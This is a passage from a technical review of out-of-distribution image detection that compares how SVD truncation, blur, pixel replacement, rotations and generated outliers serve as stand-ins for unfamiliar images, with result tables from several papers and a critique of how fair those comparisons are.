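
$$\lVert f(x) - g_0(x) \rVert^2 = \left(\frac{1}{1 + p(x)/q(x)}\right)^{2} \lVert g_1(x) - g_0(x) \rVert^2.$$

This depends only on the distance between the two random outputs and on $p(x)/q(x)$, the likelihood ratio from the previous section. An ideal SVD-RND would therefore rank images in roughly the same order as an ideal pair of generative models, without estimating either density.

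But the formula applies only to images that could occur as an original or as a truncated copy. A house number is neither, so the training loss does not constrain the predictor's output for it, and whether the detector flags it depends on how the network generalises.

SVD-RND generalises very well from truncated CIFAR-10 images to SVHN, where it raised the TNR at 95% TPR from RND's 0.008 to 0.969 and the AUROC from 0.211 to 0.981. It also improved on RND where RND already worked fairly well, raising the TNR from 0.762 to 0.956 for LSUN and from 0.736 to 0.952 for TinyImageNet.

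These figures are averages over only two training runs. They are also somewhat optimistic, because Choi and Chung chose $K$ using 1,000 images from each OOD test set, and a designer wouldn't normally have those images.

Choi and Chung looked at the nine CIFAR-10 test images that each detector scored highest. SVD-RND tended to pick blurry or barely recognisable photographs, more so than RND did. A detector of this kind will therefore raise false alarms on ordinary photographs that are out of focus.

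They also froze the first 15 layers of each trained predictor and trained a linear classifier on the output, to test how well the features distinguished the ten classes. The accuracy was 55.6% with SVD-RND, 42.1% with RND and 36.6% with random weights. Learning to separate sharp images from truncated ones apparently produces features that help to recognise objects. SVD-RND's advantage over random weights disappeared when they replaced the linear classifier with a seven-layer network, which reached 86.3% on the SVD-RND features and 86.6% on the random ones. When they froze 27 layers instead, SVD-RND again did better than random weights, with 70.3% against 66.4%.

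### Classifiers trained on randomly replaced pixels

Ren and colleagues also tried training detectors to reject damaged images, as baselines for their likelihood ratio. They damaged the images by random pixel replacement and built three kinds of classifier:

- a binary classifier that separates original images from damaged ones, with its log-odds as the score
- a classifier for the usual classes plus one extra class for damaged images, with the highest probability among the usual classes as the score
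- a classifier for the usual classes that also learns to give every class the same probability when the image is damaged, again with the highest probability as the score.

The table compares their mean AUROCs with those of an ordinary classifier and of the likelihood ratio without L2 regularisation. The last column is for DNA sequences.

| Detector | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Known against new bacteria |
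|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.734 | 0.910 | 0.634 |
| Binary classifier | 0.455 | 0.508 | 0.635 |
| Extra class for damaged inputs | 0.877 | 0.923 | 0.652 |
| Equal probabilities on damaged inputs | 0.904 | 0.809 | 0.669 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.973 | 0.931 | 0.732 |

On images, the binary classifier did no better than guessing. This is surprising, because in theory it estimates the same quantity as the likelihood ratio. With equal numbers of original and damaged images, the log-odds of an ideal binary classifier are exactly $\log p(x) - \log q(x)$.

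If the originals are all clothes, an ideal classifier would recognise an MNIST digit as damaged. Random replacement can turn any image into any other, so $q(x)$ is never zero, while $p(x)$ is practically zero for a digit. But suppose that 300 pixels of a clothing image would have to change to exactly the right values to produce the digit. At a mutation rate of 0.1, this has a probability of at most $(0.1/256)^{300}$, or about $10^{-1022}$, so the classifier's training data will never include an example.

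The damaged images in the classifier's training set are clothes with specks on them. At least at the higher mutation rates, a few grey specks on a black background are enough to identify nearly every damaged image, so a classifier that detects only specks will have almost no training error left to correct. Digits and house numbers have no such specks, so the classifier labels them as originals, just as it does clean in-distribution images, and its AUROC ends up near 0.5.

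Ren and colleagues suggest much the same explanation, that features good for detecting perturbed inputs may not generalise to OOD ones. Hendrycks and colleagues had similarly seen their classifier memorise the pattern of the noise. A pair of generative models can't take this shortcut, because each model's training loss depends on how well it predicts every pixel.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Ren and colleagues tuned the classifiers' mutation rate between 0.00001 and 0.1, while the background model usually worked best on Fashion-MNIST at 0.3. At the lowest rate, more than 99% of the Fashion-MNIST images meant to be damaged would be identical to the originals. Still, a poor choice of rate is unlikely to explain chance-level results on both pairs of image datasets.

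The other two classifiers did much better, but they had class labels, which the binary classifier and the likelihood ratio don't use. On CIFAR-10, most of their success comes from those labels. The ordinary classifier reached 0.910 against SVHN, and the extra class raised this only to 0.923, a difference about as large as the reported spread between training runs (0.011 for each). Training for equal probabilities made detection worse. The damaged images clearly helped only on Fashion-MNIST, where the ordinary classifier was weaker.

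SVD-RND most likely succeeded against SVHN without labels because of the type of damage it trains on. A network can tell truncated copies from originals because the copies lack fine detail. SVHN images lack it too, so the same cue works on them, whereas looking for specks doesn't.

SVD-RND has a second way to detect OOD images. Its predictor has to imitate a random network in detail on the originals, so it can still make large errors on an image that looks neither original nor truncated, whereas a binary classifier has to label such an image as either original or damaged. SVD-RND therefore differs from Ren and colleagues' binary classifier in both the type of damage and the training task, and comparing their scores can't show how much each difference matters. A binary classifier trained on truncated images would help to separate the two effects, but Choi and Chung didn't include one.

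### Rotations, shifts and other geometric stand-ins

Stand-ins can also be made without removing detail or adding noise. In 2018, Golan and El-Yaniv detected unfamiliar images with a classifier trained on flipped, rotated and shifted copies. Choi and Chung used such copies in their own framework instead of the truncated images, with a separate random network for each transformation. They also tried shearing, reducing the contrast and inverting the pixel values. The table shows the TNR at 95% TPR for some of these transformations.

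| Stand-in | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against LSUN | CelebA against SVHN | CelebA against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (RND) | 0.008 | 0.762 | 0.067 | 0.231 |
| SVD truncation | 0.969 | 0.956 | 0.999 | 0.897 |
| Rotation | 0.235 | 0.246 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| Flip | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.055 | 0.728 |
| Vertical shift | 0.105 | 0.649 | 0.930 | 0.887 |
| Reduced contrast | 0.468 | 0.000 | 0.701 | 0.295 |
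| Inverted pixel values | 0.473 | 0.614 | 0.766 | 0.740 |

With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, SVD truncation worked far better than the other stand-ins. Compared with plain RND, every geometric stand-in improved detection of SVHN but worsened detection of LSUN. Rotation lowered the LSUN score from 0.762 to 0.246.

The formula for the ideal predictor suggests why a stand-in can do harm. If a transformed image could just as well be an original, $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are about equal, and the ideal predictor outputs the average of its two targets. Every in-distribution image then gets a substantial error, so a large error no longer distinguishes OOD images. A left-right flip should have this problem, because a mirror image of a horse is as plausible a photograph as the original. A 180-degree rotation of a frog photographed from above is similarly hard to recognise as a rotation.

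A few such images are enough to ruin the TNR, because it depends on the highest-scoring 5% of in-distribution images. With reduced contrast as the stand-in, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against LSUN was 0.859, but the TNR was 0.000. At least 5% of the CIFAR-10 images must have scored higher than practically every LSUN image. These were probably photographs that had low contrast to begin with.

CelebA suits rotation much better. Nearly all the faces are upright and centred, so a rotated or shifted face is easy to recognise as altered, and doing so requires some knowledge of where eyes and mouths belong. Rotation beat SVD truncation at detecting CIFAR-10 images, with a TNR of 0.937 against 0.897, but SVD truncation was better on SVHN.

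Because the predictor seems to learn different things from the two kinds of stand-in, Choi and Chung combined them, training it to separate original faces from truncated copies and from rotated ones. This raised the TNR for CIFAR-10 from 0.897 to 0.993, so the detector wrongly accepted 0.7% of CIFAR-10 images instead of 10.3%. Combining truncation with vertical shifts gave 0.982. Both combinations kept the TNR for SVHN at 0.999.

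Choi and Chung report these combinations only for CelebA. The gain may not carry over to CIFAR-10, where rotation alone did so much damage.

### DisCoPatch and its imperfect copies

SVD truncation applies the same rule to every image throughout training. In more recent methods, a network produces the stand-ins, so they can become harder to recognise as the detector improves. *DisCoPatch* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, International Conference on Computer Vision, 2025) trains a VAE and a detector against each other. Its in-distribution data are 256×256-pixel ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes, and it trains on random 64×64 patches of them.

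The VAE supplies two kinds of negative example. It encodes and decodes real patches, which gives slightly faulty copies, and it decodes random numbers, which gives entirely artificial patches. The detector, called a discriminator, learns to separate real patches from both. Meanwhile, the VAE learns to reconstruct its input and to produce patches that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, only the discriminator is needed.

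The VAE's reconstructions resemble blurred images because the VAE compresses each patch from 12,288 pixel values to 1,024 numbers and loses fine detail. The artificial patches tend to have the opposite fault, since networks trained this way often produce unnatural fine detail. According to Caetano and colleagues, the discriminator learns to detect missing detail from the reconstructions and excess detail from the artificial patches. If this is right, DisCoPatch should avoid the main weakness of a detector trained only on blurred images.

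The discriminator's final score for an image is the average over its patches. With 64 patches per image, the main results were:

| OOD images | DisCoPatch AUROC | Best AUROC among the other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs with blur, noise and other corruptions | 0.972 | 0.913 |
| SSB-hard (other classes, similar to ImageNet's) | 0.958 | 0.894 |
| NINCO (other classes, similar to ImageNet's) | 0.943 | 0.937 |
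| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 0.944 | 0.977 |

The abstract of the paper gives 95.5% instead of 97.2% for corrupted images.

DisCoPatch uses no labels, while most of its rivals in this comparison build on classifiers that learned the ImageNet classes, which makes its results on unfamiliar classes more impressive. On corrupted images, however, the test favours DisCoPatch. A good classifier should recognise a slightly blurred horse as a horse, so a detector built on one is less likely to flag the image. The supplement to *DisCoPatch* (2025) shows this for MOODv2, one of the rivals, whose AUROC was only 0.580 for the mildest Gaussian blur and 0.803 for the strongest. DisCoPatch also trains on blurry copies and is then tested partly on blurry photographs.

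Much of the performance also depends on batch normalisation, so the negative examples don't account for all of it. Batch normalisation rescales each feature inside a network by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. During training, these statistics come from the current batch of images. At test time, a network normally uses averages saved from training, but Caetano and colleagues still use the statistics of the current batch.

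In a version of the experiment with whole images, a discriminator that used saved averages had an AUROC of 0.384 on similar classes, which is worse than guessing. With statistics from the current batch, the same discriminator reached 0.649 when each batch contained one image and 1.000 when it contained 256. But every batch was either all in-distribution or all OOD, and it is much easier to classify 256 images that are known to belong together than to classify a single image.

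Patches solve this problem because all the patches in a batch can come from one image, so the results in the table above apply to single images. Batch normalisation still matters. When Caetano and colleagues retrained DisCoPatch with instance normalisation, which rescales each patch separately, the AUROC on corrupted images fell from 0.972 to 0.862.

How the discriminator detects unfamiliar classes is unclear. Each patch covers a sixteenth of the picture, often too little to identify the object, and training includes no information about which classes exist. The discriminator may be responding to differences in how each dataset's images were collected, resized or compressed. A test on new classes from the same source, with identical processing, would show whether this is the case.

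### Regmi's synthetic outliers

Regmi, in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2026), goes back to a classifier with labels. The training task is almost the same as in Ren and colleagues' third baseline. The classifier learns to recognise ordinary images and to give all classes equal probability on damaged ones. The loss is

$$-\log p_y(x) + \lambda \sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c(x') \log\big(C\,p_c(x')\big),$$

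where $p_c$ is the probability the classifier gives to class $c$, $y$ is the correct class, $C$ is the number of classes, and $x'$ is the damaged copy of $x$. The second term is zero when all the probabilities equal $1/C$. The weight $\lambda$ sets its importance. Regmi also standardises the classifier's internal features, to keep it from becoming overconfident.

What is new is mainly the damage, which aims at the object and spares its surroundings. Let $G$ be the gradient of the classifier's raw score for the correct class, $z_y$, with respect to the pixels. It is large where changing a pixel would affect the classification most. Regmi keeps only the largest values, for example the top 10%, sets the others to zero, and adds a multiple $\alpha$ of the result to the image:

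$$x' = x + \alpha\,G_{\text{top}}, \qquad z_y(x') \approx z_y(x) + \alpha \lVert G_{\text{top}} \rVert^2.$$

For small $\alpha$, the approximation holds and shows that the change makes the classifier more confident in the original class. With a large $\alpha$, the change also destroys the object's appearance. The resulting image no longer shows the object, but the classifier would still assign it to the object's class, which is the kind of mistake that training should correct. Subtracting the gradient does similar damage but makes the classifier less confident, so the training example is easier.

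Regmi also tests simpler ways to damage an image, such as shuffling a random subset of its pixels among their positions or shuffling only the pixels with the largest gradients. Unlike random replacement, shuffling whole pixels does not change the image's overall distribution of colours.

The supplement to *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* compares these methods. The table gives the best AUROC among the settings tried. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this AUROC is an average over five OOD datasets, including SVHN and MNIST. For aircraft and cars, the OOD images show vehicle models that Regmi left out of training.

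| Damage | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling random pixels | 0.983 | 0.902 | | |
| Shuffling high-gradient pixels | 0.983 | 0.914 | 0.839 | 0.855 |
| Adding the gradient | 0.980 | 0.883 | 0.898 | 0.919 |
| Adding Gaussian noise | 0.981 | 0.883 | | |

On CIFAR-10 the type of damage made almost no difference, and Regmi's final method for this dataset shuffles a random 20% of the pixels. Choosing the pixels carefully helped on CIFAR-100. Adding the gradient clearly helped only on aircraft and cars, where OOD images look very similar to in-distribution ones.

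The good results for shuffling and Gaussian noise seem to contradict those of Ren and colleagues, whose classifier got worse at detecting SVHN when it was trained to give every class equal probability on noisy images. Regmi's classifier reached an AUROC of 0.986 on SVHN when trained with shuffled pixels. But the two studies differ in the type of damage, the network, the feature standardisation and the final score, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

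Little of the improvement comes from the choice of final score. For CIFAR-10, Regmi uses SCALE, which adjusts the classifier's features before computing the score. With the highest class probability as the score instead, the average AUROC was still 0.978, compared with 0.911 for an ordinary classifier.

Regmi's results for rotation also differ from Choi and Chung's. Regmi's comparison includes RotPred, a classifier that also learns to predict how far an image is rotated. It had an AUROC of 0.987 on SVHN, about the same as Regmi's own method. Rotation did poorly on CIFAR-10 in Choi and Chung's experiments, but this may be due more to their framework, or to the lack of labels, than to rotation itself.

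Regmi presents the method as needing no external data. This is true for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where training starts from scratch, but for aircraft and cars, training starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Regmi also tunes settings of the detection score on validation OOD data. None of these results can be compared directly with those of SVD-RND, which used neither labels nor a pretrained network.

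Regmi's experiment on the Waterbirds dataset shows most clearly why the damage should be selective. The dataset has land birds and water birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, and in about 90% of the training images the background matches the bird. The OOD images are backgrounds without birds. A classifier that relies on the background will confidently classify an empty lake as a water bird.

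Regmi got an AUROC of 0.965 when he shuffled a random 5% of the pixels, and 0.893 when he shuffled all of them. A fully shuffled image is coloured noise, so the classifier can learn to reject it without learning anything about birds or lakes. Shuffling the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients gave 0.974. This damages mainly the bird and leaves the lake, so the classifier has to learn that a lake alone doesn't make an image in-distribution.

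## Which perturbation works on which dataset

Choi, Yoon and colleagues compared SVD truncation, frequency truncation, Gaussian blur and random pixel replacement, in both the likelihood ratio and RND, and found that none works on every dataset. A perturbation that helps a detector reject house numbers almost perfectly can be useless for rejecting faces or handwriting. The best evidence is in the appendix of their 2021 paper, because the main text relies on a single pair of datasets.

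### Faces at nine levels of brightness

That pair is CIFAR-10 against CelebA. Choi, Yoon and colleagues reasoned that the perturbations barely change an image's overall brightness, so a detector trained on them might fail on unusually dark or bright OOD images. They varied the brightness of the CelebA faces from 0.2 to 1.8 times normal and tested every detector at each level.

The likelihood ratio used two VAEs with the same architecture and no L2 regularisation. The RND detectors followed Choi and Chung's design. Both methods used SVD truncation with $K = 28$, frequency truncation with 28 coefficients kept, the 3-pixel Gaussian blur with $\sigma = 0.8$, and random pixel replacement with $\mu = 0.2$.

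The table gives the AUROC at each of the nine brightness levels, then the mean and standard deviation (SD) across them. ROSE is the paper's own score, which needs no stand-ins.

| Brightness | Ratio, SVD | Ratio, DCT | Ratio, Gaussian | Ratio, random | RND, SVD | RND, DCT | RND, Gaussian | RND, random | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2× | 0.575 | 0.822 | 0.941 | 0.010 | 0.183 | 0.516 | 0.053 | 0.010 | 0.954 |
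| 0.4× | 0.557 | 0.746 | 0.777 | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.064 | 0.073 | 0.037 | 0.890 |
| 0.6× | 0.440 | 0.562 | 0.657 | 0.205 | 0.120 | 0.196 | 0.187 | 0.140 | 0.818 |
| 0.8× | 0.388 | 0.461 | 0.577 | 0.269 | 0.358 | 0.335 | 0.335 | 0.303 | 0.774 |
| 1× | 0.324 | 0.373 | 0.458 | 0.333 | 0.566 | 0.548 | 0.554 | 0.577 | 0.778 |
| 1.2× | 0.564 | 0.463 | 0.087 | 0.564 | 0.733 | 0.737 | 0.748 | 0.794 | 0.871 |
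| 1.4× | 0.630 | 0.459 | 0.019 | 0.721 | 0.825 | 0.836 | 0.849 | 0.892 | 0.928 |
| 1.6× | 0.593 | 0.416 | 0.007 | 0.811 | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.897 | 0.933 | 0.960 |
| 1.8× | 0.524 | 0.371 | 0.004 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.917 | 0.950 | 0.976 |
| Mean | 0.511 | 0.519 | 0.392 | 0.430 | 0.514 | 0.556 | 0.513 | 0.515 | 0.883 |
| SD | 0.097 | 0.153 | 0.348 | 0.302 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.337 | 0.374 | 0.074 |

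At normal brightness, none of the eight detectors that used stand-ins worked well. The ratio did worse than guessing with every perturbation, and RND did only slightly better.

With the ratio, Gaussian blur and random replacement had almost opposite results. As the faces got brighter, the AUROC fell from 0.941 to 0.004 with Gaussian blur and rose from 0.010 to 0.870 with random replacement. The mean AUROCs of 0.392 and 0.430 don't show that each was very good at one end of the brightness range and nearly always wrong at the other.

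With RND, the choice of perturbation hardly mattered. From 0.4× brightness upwards, the four versions never differed by more than 0.08 at the same brightness, while each gained more than 0.8 over that range. A possible reason is that the score in the simplified linear version of RND is a squared error, so multiplying every pixel by 0.2 multiplies the score by 0.04, and multiplying by 1.8 multiplies it by 3.24. Dark images would then look familiar whichever perturbation was used.

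The test also can't separate the effect of brightness from that of contrast, because it changes both. The paper doesn't describe how it brightens an image, but the results for Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, suggest that it multiplies the pixel values and clips them at white. Omniglot is almost purely black and white, so multiplying by more than 1 should leave it practically unchanged, and most of its scores barely change when brightness is raised above normal. If the test does multiply pixel values, a face at 0.2× has only a fifth of its normal contrast, and its fine detail is fainter too.

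Choi, Yoon and colleagues repeated the test on SVHN, where RND was much steadier. With SVD truncation, its AUROC stayed between 0.944 and 0.993 and averaged 0.971, compared with 0.894 for ROSE. (The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.032 for those nine scores, but it works out to about 0.013.) RND averaged 0.942 with Gaussian blur, 0.917 with frequency truncation and only 0.200 with random replacement. The paper's general claim that detectors trained on perturbed images are unstable is too broad, because it holds for faces, but RND with any of the three blurring methods reliably detected house numbers at every brightness.

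### Eight kinds of OOD image

The appendix also compares the perturbations across datasets, using the same settings and the same in-distribution data, CIFAR-10. The noise images have random pixel values, and each constant image has a single colour. For comparison, the second column gives the AUROC of the VAE's likelihood alone.

| OOD images | Likelihood | Ratio, SVD | Ratio, DCT | Ratio, Gaussian | Ratio, random | RND, SVD | RND, DCT | RND, Gaussian | RND, random |
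|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.081 | 0.913 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.050 | 0.978 | 0.907 | 0.939 | 0.147 |
| CelebA | 0.428 | 0.324 | 0.373 | 0.458 | 0.333 | 0.566 | 0.548 | 0.554 | 0.577 |
| LSUN | 0.595 | 0.581 | 0.573 | 0.485 | 0.576 | 0.563 | 0.553 | 0.564 | 0.573 |
| MNIST | 0.000 | 0.731 | 0.157 | 0.117 | 0.825 | 0.937 | 0.897 | 0.961 | 0.933 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.038 | 0.655 | 0.348 | 0.230 | 0.783 | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.841 | 0.788 |
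| NotMNIST | 0.030 | 0.163 | 0.154 | 0.092 | 0.506 | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.985 | 0.964 |
| Noise | 1.000 | 0.906 | 0.981 | 0.839 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Constant | 0.277 | 0.418 | 0.928 | 0.713 | 0.223 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.828 |
| Mixture | 0.246 | 0.536 | 0.456 | 0.407 | 0.610 | 0.866 | 0.846 | 0.871 | 0.777 |

For the likelihood ratio, Gaussian blur was the best perturbation on SVHN, scoring 0.947, but the worst on MNIST, scoring 0.117. Random replacement scored 0.050 on SVHN and 0.825 on MNIST. The gap between perturbations was even larger on Omniglot at normal brightness, where random replacement scored 0.961 and the other three scored 0.033 or less (with $K = 22$ instead of 28 for SVD truncation).

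RND is less sensitive to the choice of perturbation. Random replacement failed badly on SVHN and did worse on constant images, but elsewhere it came within about 0.05 of the other perturbations or beat them. All four versions detected MNIST and NotMNIST well, so those images may be detectable even without the stand-ins. The comparison doesn't include a row for plain RND, which would have settled this.

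No combination detected CelebA or LSUN well. The highest AUROC with stand-ins on either dataset was 0.581, and on LSUN the VAE's likelihood alone did slightly better.

The mixture in the last row of the table contains equal numbers of images from ten sources: the eight in the table, Omniglot and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). Random replacement has the highest score among the ratios, but half of the mixture consists of small greyscale datasets, on which it does relatively well. The AUROC against an equal mixture is the average of the separate AUROCs, so we can also average only the three photographic datasets (SVHN, CelebA and LSUN). Random replacement then has the lowest score of the four, 0.32, and Gaussian blur has the highest, 0.63.

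### Random replacement with other generative models

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) had also found that the ratio did poorly on SVHN with random replacement. In *Likelihood Regret*, they tested the method on VAEs and got 0.265 for the same pair, or 0.28 according to their main text. Ren and colleagues had reported 0.931 with PixelCNN++.

The next table compares the two sets of VAE results, labelled by year, and adds the 2021 results for Glow. All the ratios use random replacement.

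| In-distribution against OOD | Likelihood, VAE 2020 | Ratio, VAE 2020 | Likelihood, VAE 2021 | Ratio, VAE 2021 | Ratio, Glow 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | 0.201 | 0.924 | 0.161 | 0.844 | 0.850 |
| Fashion-MNIST against NotMNIST | 0.943 | 0.996 | 0.980 | 0.950 | 0.500 |
| Fashion-MNIST against SVHN | 0.999 | 0.785 | 0.999 | 0.624 | 0.147 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.193 | 0.265 | 0.081 | 0.050 | 0.479 |
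| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.465 | 0.447 | 0.428 | 0.333 | 0.732 |
| CIFAR-10 against LSUN | 0.494 | 0.632 | 0.595 | 0.593 | 0.832 |
| CIFAR-10 against MNIST | 0.008 | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.825 | 0.002 |

(The 2021 paper lists the VAE's ratio for LSUN twice, as 0.576 and 0.593, apparently with identical settings. Small differences in these tables therefore mean little.)

The gap between 0.265 and 0.050 on SVHN is large, even though Choi, Yoon and colleagues used Xiao and colleagues' published code. Xiao and colleagues applied strong L2 regularisation to the background model, gave their VAE 100 hidden variables instead of 200 and trained it for twice as long on CIFAR-10. Any of these differences could explain the gap. Both results are far below chance, so random replacement failed for this pair with a VAE in both studies.

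Adding a background model can also worsen detection where likelihood alone already works. For a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST, likelihood detected SVHN almost perfectly, scoring 0.999 in both papers, but the ratio scored 0.785 in one and 0.624 in the other. Xiao and colleagues saw a smaller drop, from 0.982 to 0.936, when they trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that the ratio depends on how differently the two models predict individual pixels, and that a VAE "smooths out" this difference because it compresses the image. This fits the failure on SVHN but doesn't explain why the ratio works for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, where the VAE also compresses images.

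They also point out that VAEs separate datasets less clearly by likelihood. SVHN's average advantage over CIFAR-10 was 0.49 bits per dimension with their VAE, compared with 1.18 with PixelCNN and 1.40 with Glow. But the smaller gap can't explain the failure on its own, because this advantage is the error the ratio has to correct, and a smaller error should be easier to correct.

The choice of model matters as much as the choice of perturbation. When the models were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against MNIST, random replacement worked with the VAE, scoring 0.825, but failed with Glow, scoring 0.002. The Glow result agrees with the earlier calculation that plain black pixels raise the ratio when the background model is trained on noise. On CelebA and LSUN, however, Glow scored well above the VAE.

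### Choi and Chung's three kinds of blurring

Choi and Chung tested fewer perturbations but more in-distribution datasets. The table shows the AUROCs, with plain RND for comparison.

| In-distribution against OOD | SVD truncation | Frequency truncation | Gaussian blur | Plain RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.981 | 0.944 | 0.624 | 0.211 |
| CIFAR-10 against LSUN | 0.985 | 0.948 | 0.952 | 0.941 |
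| CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet | 0.982 | 0.925 | 0.923 | 0.923 |
| TinyImageNet against SVHN | 0.983 | 0.950 | 0.993 | 0.079 |
| TinyImageNet against CIFAR-10 | 0.969 | 0.317 | 0.497 | 0.184 |
| TinyImageNet against CIFAR-100 | 0.960 | 0.403 | 0.551 | 0.213 |
| LSUN against SVHN | 0.986 | 0.984 | 0.993 | 0.190 |
| LSUN against CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.508 | 0.538 | 0.430 |
| LSUN against CIFAR-100 | 0.801 | 0.575 | 0.601 | 0.467 |
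| CelebA against SVHN | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.410 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.963 | 0.854 | 0.824 | 0.743 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-100 | 0.964 | 0.879 | 0.845 | 0.741 |

Nearly every kind of blurring works well for detecting house numbers (SVHN) as out-of-distribution. With TinyImageNet or LSUN as the in-distribution data, Gaussian blur has a slightly higher AUROC than SVD truncation, but SVD truncation does better at a practical threshold. When the detector accepts 95% of TinyImageNet images, it rejects 99.1% of SVHN images with SVD truncation and 98.2% with Gaussian blur. For LSUN, the figures are 99.5% and 98.6%.

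The methods perform differently on natural photographs. With TinyImageNet as the in-distribution data, the detector with Gaussian blur scored 0.993 on SVHN but only 0.497 on CIFAR-10, where SVD truncation scored 0.969. A score of 0.497 is chance level, so the blur detector is not usable on CIFAR-10, but it is still a large improvement on plain RND, which rated CIFAR-10 images as more familiar than TinyImageNet images in about four out of five pairs.

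Plain RND already scored above 0.92 with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and LSUN or TinyImageNet as the OOD data. On these pairs, Gaussian blur and frequency truncation added almost nothing, and only SVD truncation made a clear difference. Without the last column, all three perturbations would look effective.

### Whether the scores fit what each operation removes

The simplest explanation is that blurred stand-ins help when the OOD images are smoother than the training images. This fits the SVHN results in both papers, except Choi and Chung's 0.624 for Gaussian blur. It also fits the brightness tests of the Gaussian-blur ratio, where the AUROC fell on both CelebA and SVHN as the images got brighter, because brightening an image should strengthen its fine detail until pixels start to clip. MNIST and NotMNIST have very sharp edges, and the same ratio scored them as in-distribution, as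 expected.

Other results don't fit. The ratio with a blurred background model detected pure noise with an AUROC between 0.839 and 0.981, even though noise has more fine detail than any photograph and so should have scored as very familiar. Perhaps neither VAE can represent noise, in which case the difference between two extremely low likelihoods may have little to do with blurring. Constant images are the smoothest possible, yet the ratio with SVD truncation had an AUROC of only 0.418 on them. Darkening SVHN to 0.2× lowered that ratio's AUROC from 0.913 to 0.296, when it should have made SVHN easier to detect.

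Results on handwriting are also contradictory. With $K = 22$, the ratio with SVD truncation scored 0.984 on MNIST and 0.001 on Omniglot, although both consist of sharp strokes on an even background. The cause may be that MNIST digits are white on black, whereas Omniglot characters are normally black on white, but nobody has tested this.

It is also unclear why SVD truncation does so much better than Gaussian blur on TinyImageNet against CIFAR-10. Plain RND tends to make larger errors on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-10, whichever of the two it trains on. This could be because the shrunken TinyImageNet images contain more fine detail, so that CIFAR-10 images resemble slightly smoother versions of them. But in that case, mildly blurred TinyImageNet images should be an ideal stand-in for CIFAR-10.

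Gaussian blur may give the network an easy shortcut. The 3-pixel blur almost removes the highest spatial frequency a pixel grid can hold, so the network could identify almost every blurred copy by checking for that frequency. House numbers may also have little of it, while CIFAR-10 photographs may have enough to pass as originals. SVD truncation can leave sharp vertical and horizontal edges intact, so the same check wouldn't reliably identify its copies. The network would have to learn something about the structure of the whole image, which might generalise better. This is conjecture. A simple first check would be to measure how much fine detail each dataset contains, but neither paper reports this.

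In 2026, Lu and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and found that adding faint Gaussian noise to SVHN images moved their likelihood from above that of CIFAR-10 to below it. They give the variance of the noise as 0.0064, but the variance of the pixel values rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027. That increase fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, which is about 1.6 grey levels out of 255 and practically invisible. If that figure is right, perturbations that add or remove fine detail can easily have opposite effects on a detector that uses likelihood, and so could differences in how researchers resize or compress their images.

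### How fair the comparisons are

Image preparation may explain the largest disagreement between the two papers that compared the perturbations. For CIFAR-10 against LSUN, Choi and Chung got between 0.948 and 0.985 with their three blurring methods, while Choi, Yoon and colleagues got between 0.553 and 0.564 with the same type of detector and code from the same repository. The later paper shrank the shorter side of each LSUN photograph to 32 pixels and cropped the centre. Choi and Chung say only that they resized everything to 32×32. If their program skipped pixels instead of averaging them, it would have left jagged detail that RND scores as unfamiliar. This would also explain why plain RND did well on LSUN in their experiments. Neither paper names its resizing method, so this can't be confirmed from the published descriptions.

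The results for Gaussian blur on SVHN also conflict. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, Choi and Chung reported 0.624, while the later paper reported 0.939. Their results are much closer for SVD truncation (0.981 and 0.978) and frequency truncation (0.944 and 0.907), so the difference seems specific to Gaussian blur. Choi and Chung tried several kernel shapes, including the 3×3 one used in the later paper. OpenCV, a common image library, uses a default standard deviation of 0.8 for a kernel of that width, so they may even have tested the same blur. SVD truncation scores higher than Gaussian blur by 0.357 in Choi and Chung's results and by 0.039 in the later paper. The second figure is a better guide to what a 3×3 blur can achieve, since the later paper fully specifies its kernel.

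Even with a suitable kernel, the comparison would be uneven. Choi and Chung's widest kernel, at 5 pixels, is too narrow to remove much coarse structure. The strongest blur that a Gaussian kernel of that width can approach is an equal weighting of all five pixels, which would still preserve 65% of the height of a wave that repeats every 10 pixels. Frequency truncation removes much more: if a program keeps the 28 lowest-frequency coefficients per channel, the finest remaining wave repeats about every 11 pixels. Choi and Chung's tables therefore compare a weak Gaussian blur with a severe frequency truncation, and neither paper matched the perturbations by how much they change an image.

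SVD truncation had a further advantage on TinyImageNet and LSUN, where each training image had two damaged copies. In one copy, Choi and Chung discarded as few as 8 of the 32 singular values, which removes only a little detail. With frequency truncation, on the likelier reading of $K$, both copies kept at most about 5% of the coefficients, so the detector never trained on a mildly damaged copy. This may be why frequency truncation scored only 0.317 on CIFAR-10, if CIFAR-10 photographs are just slightly smoother than TinyImageNet ones. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well frequency truncation could do at its best.

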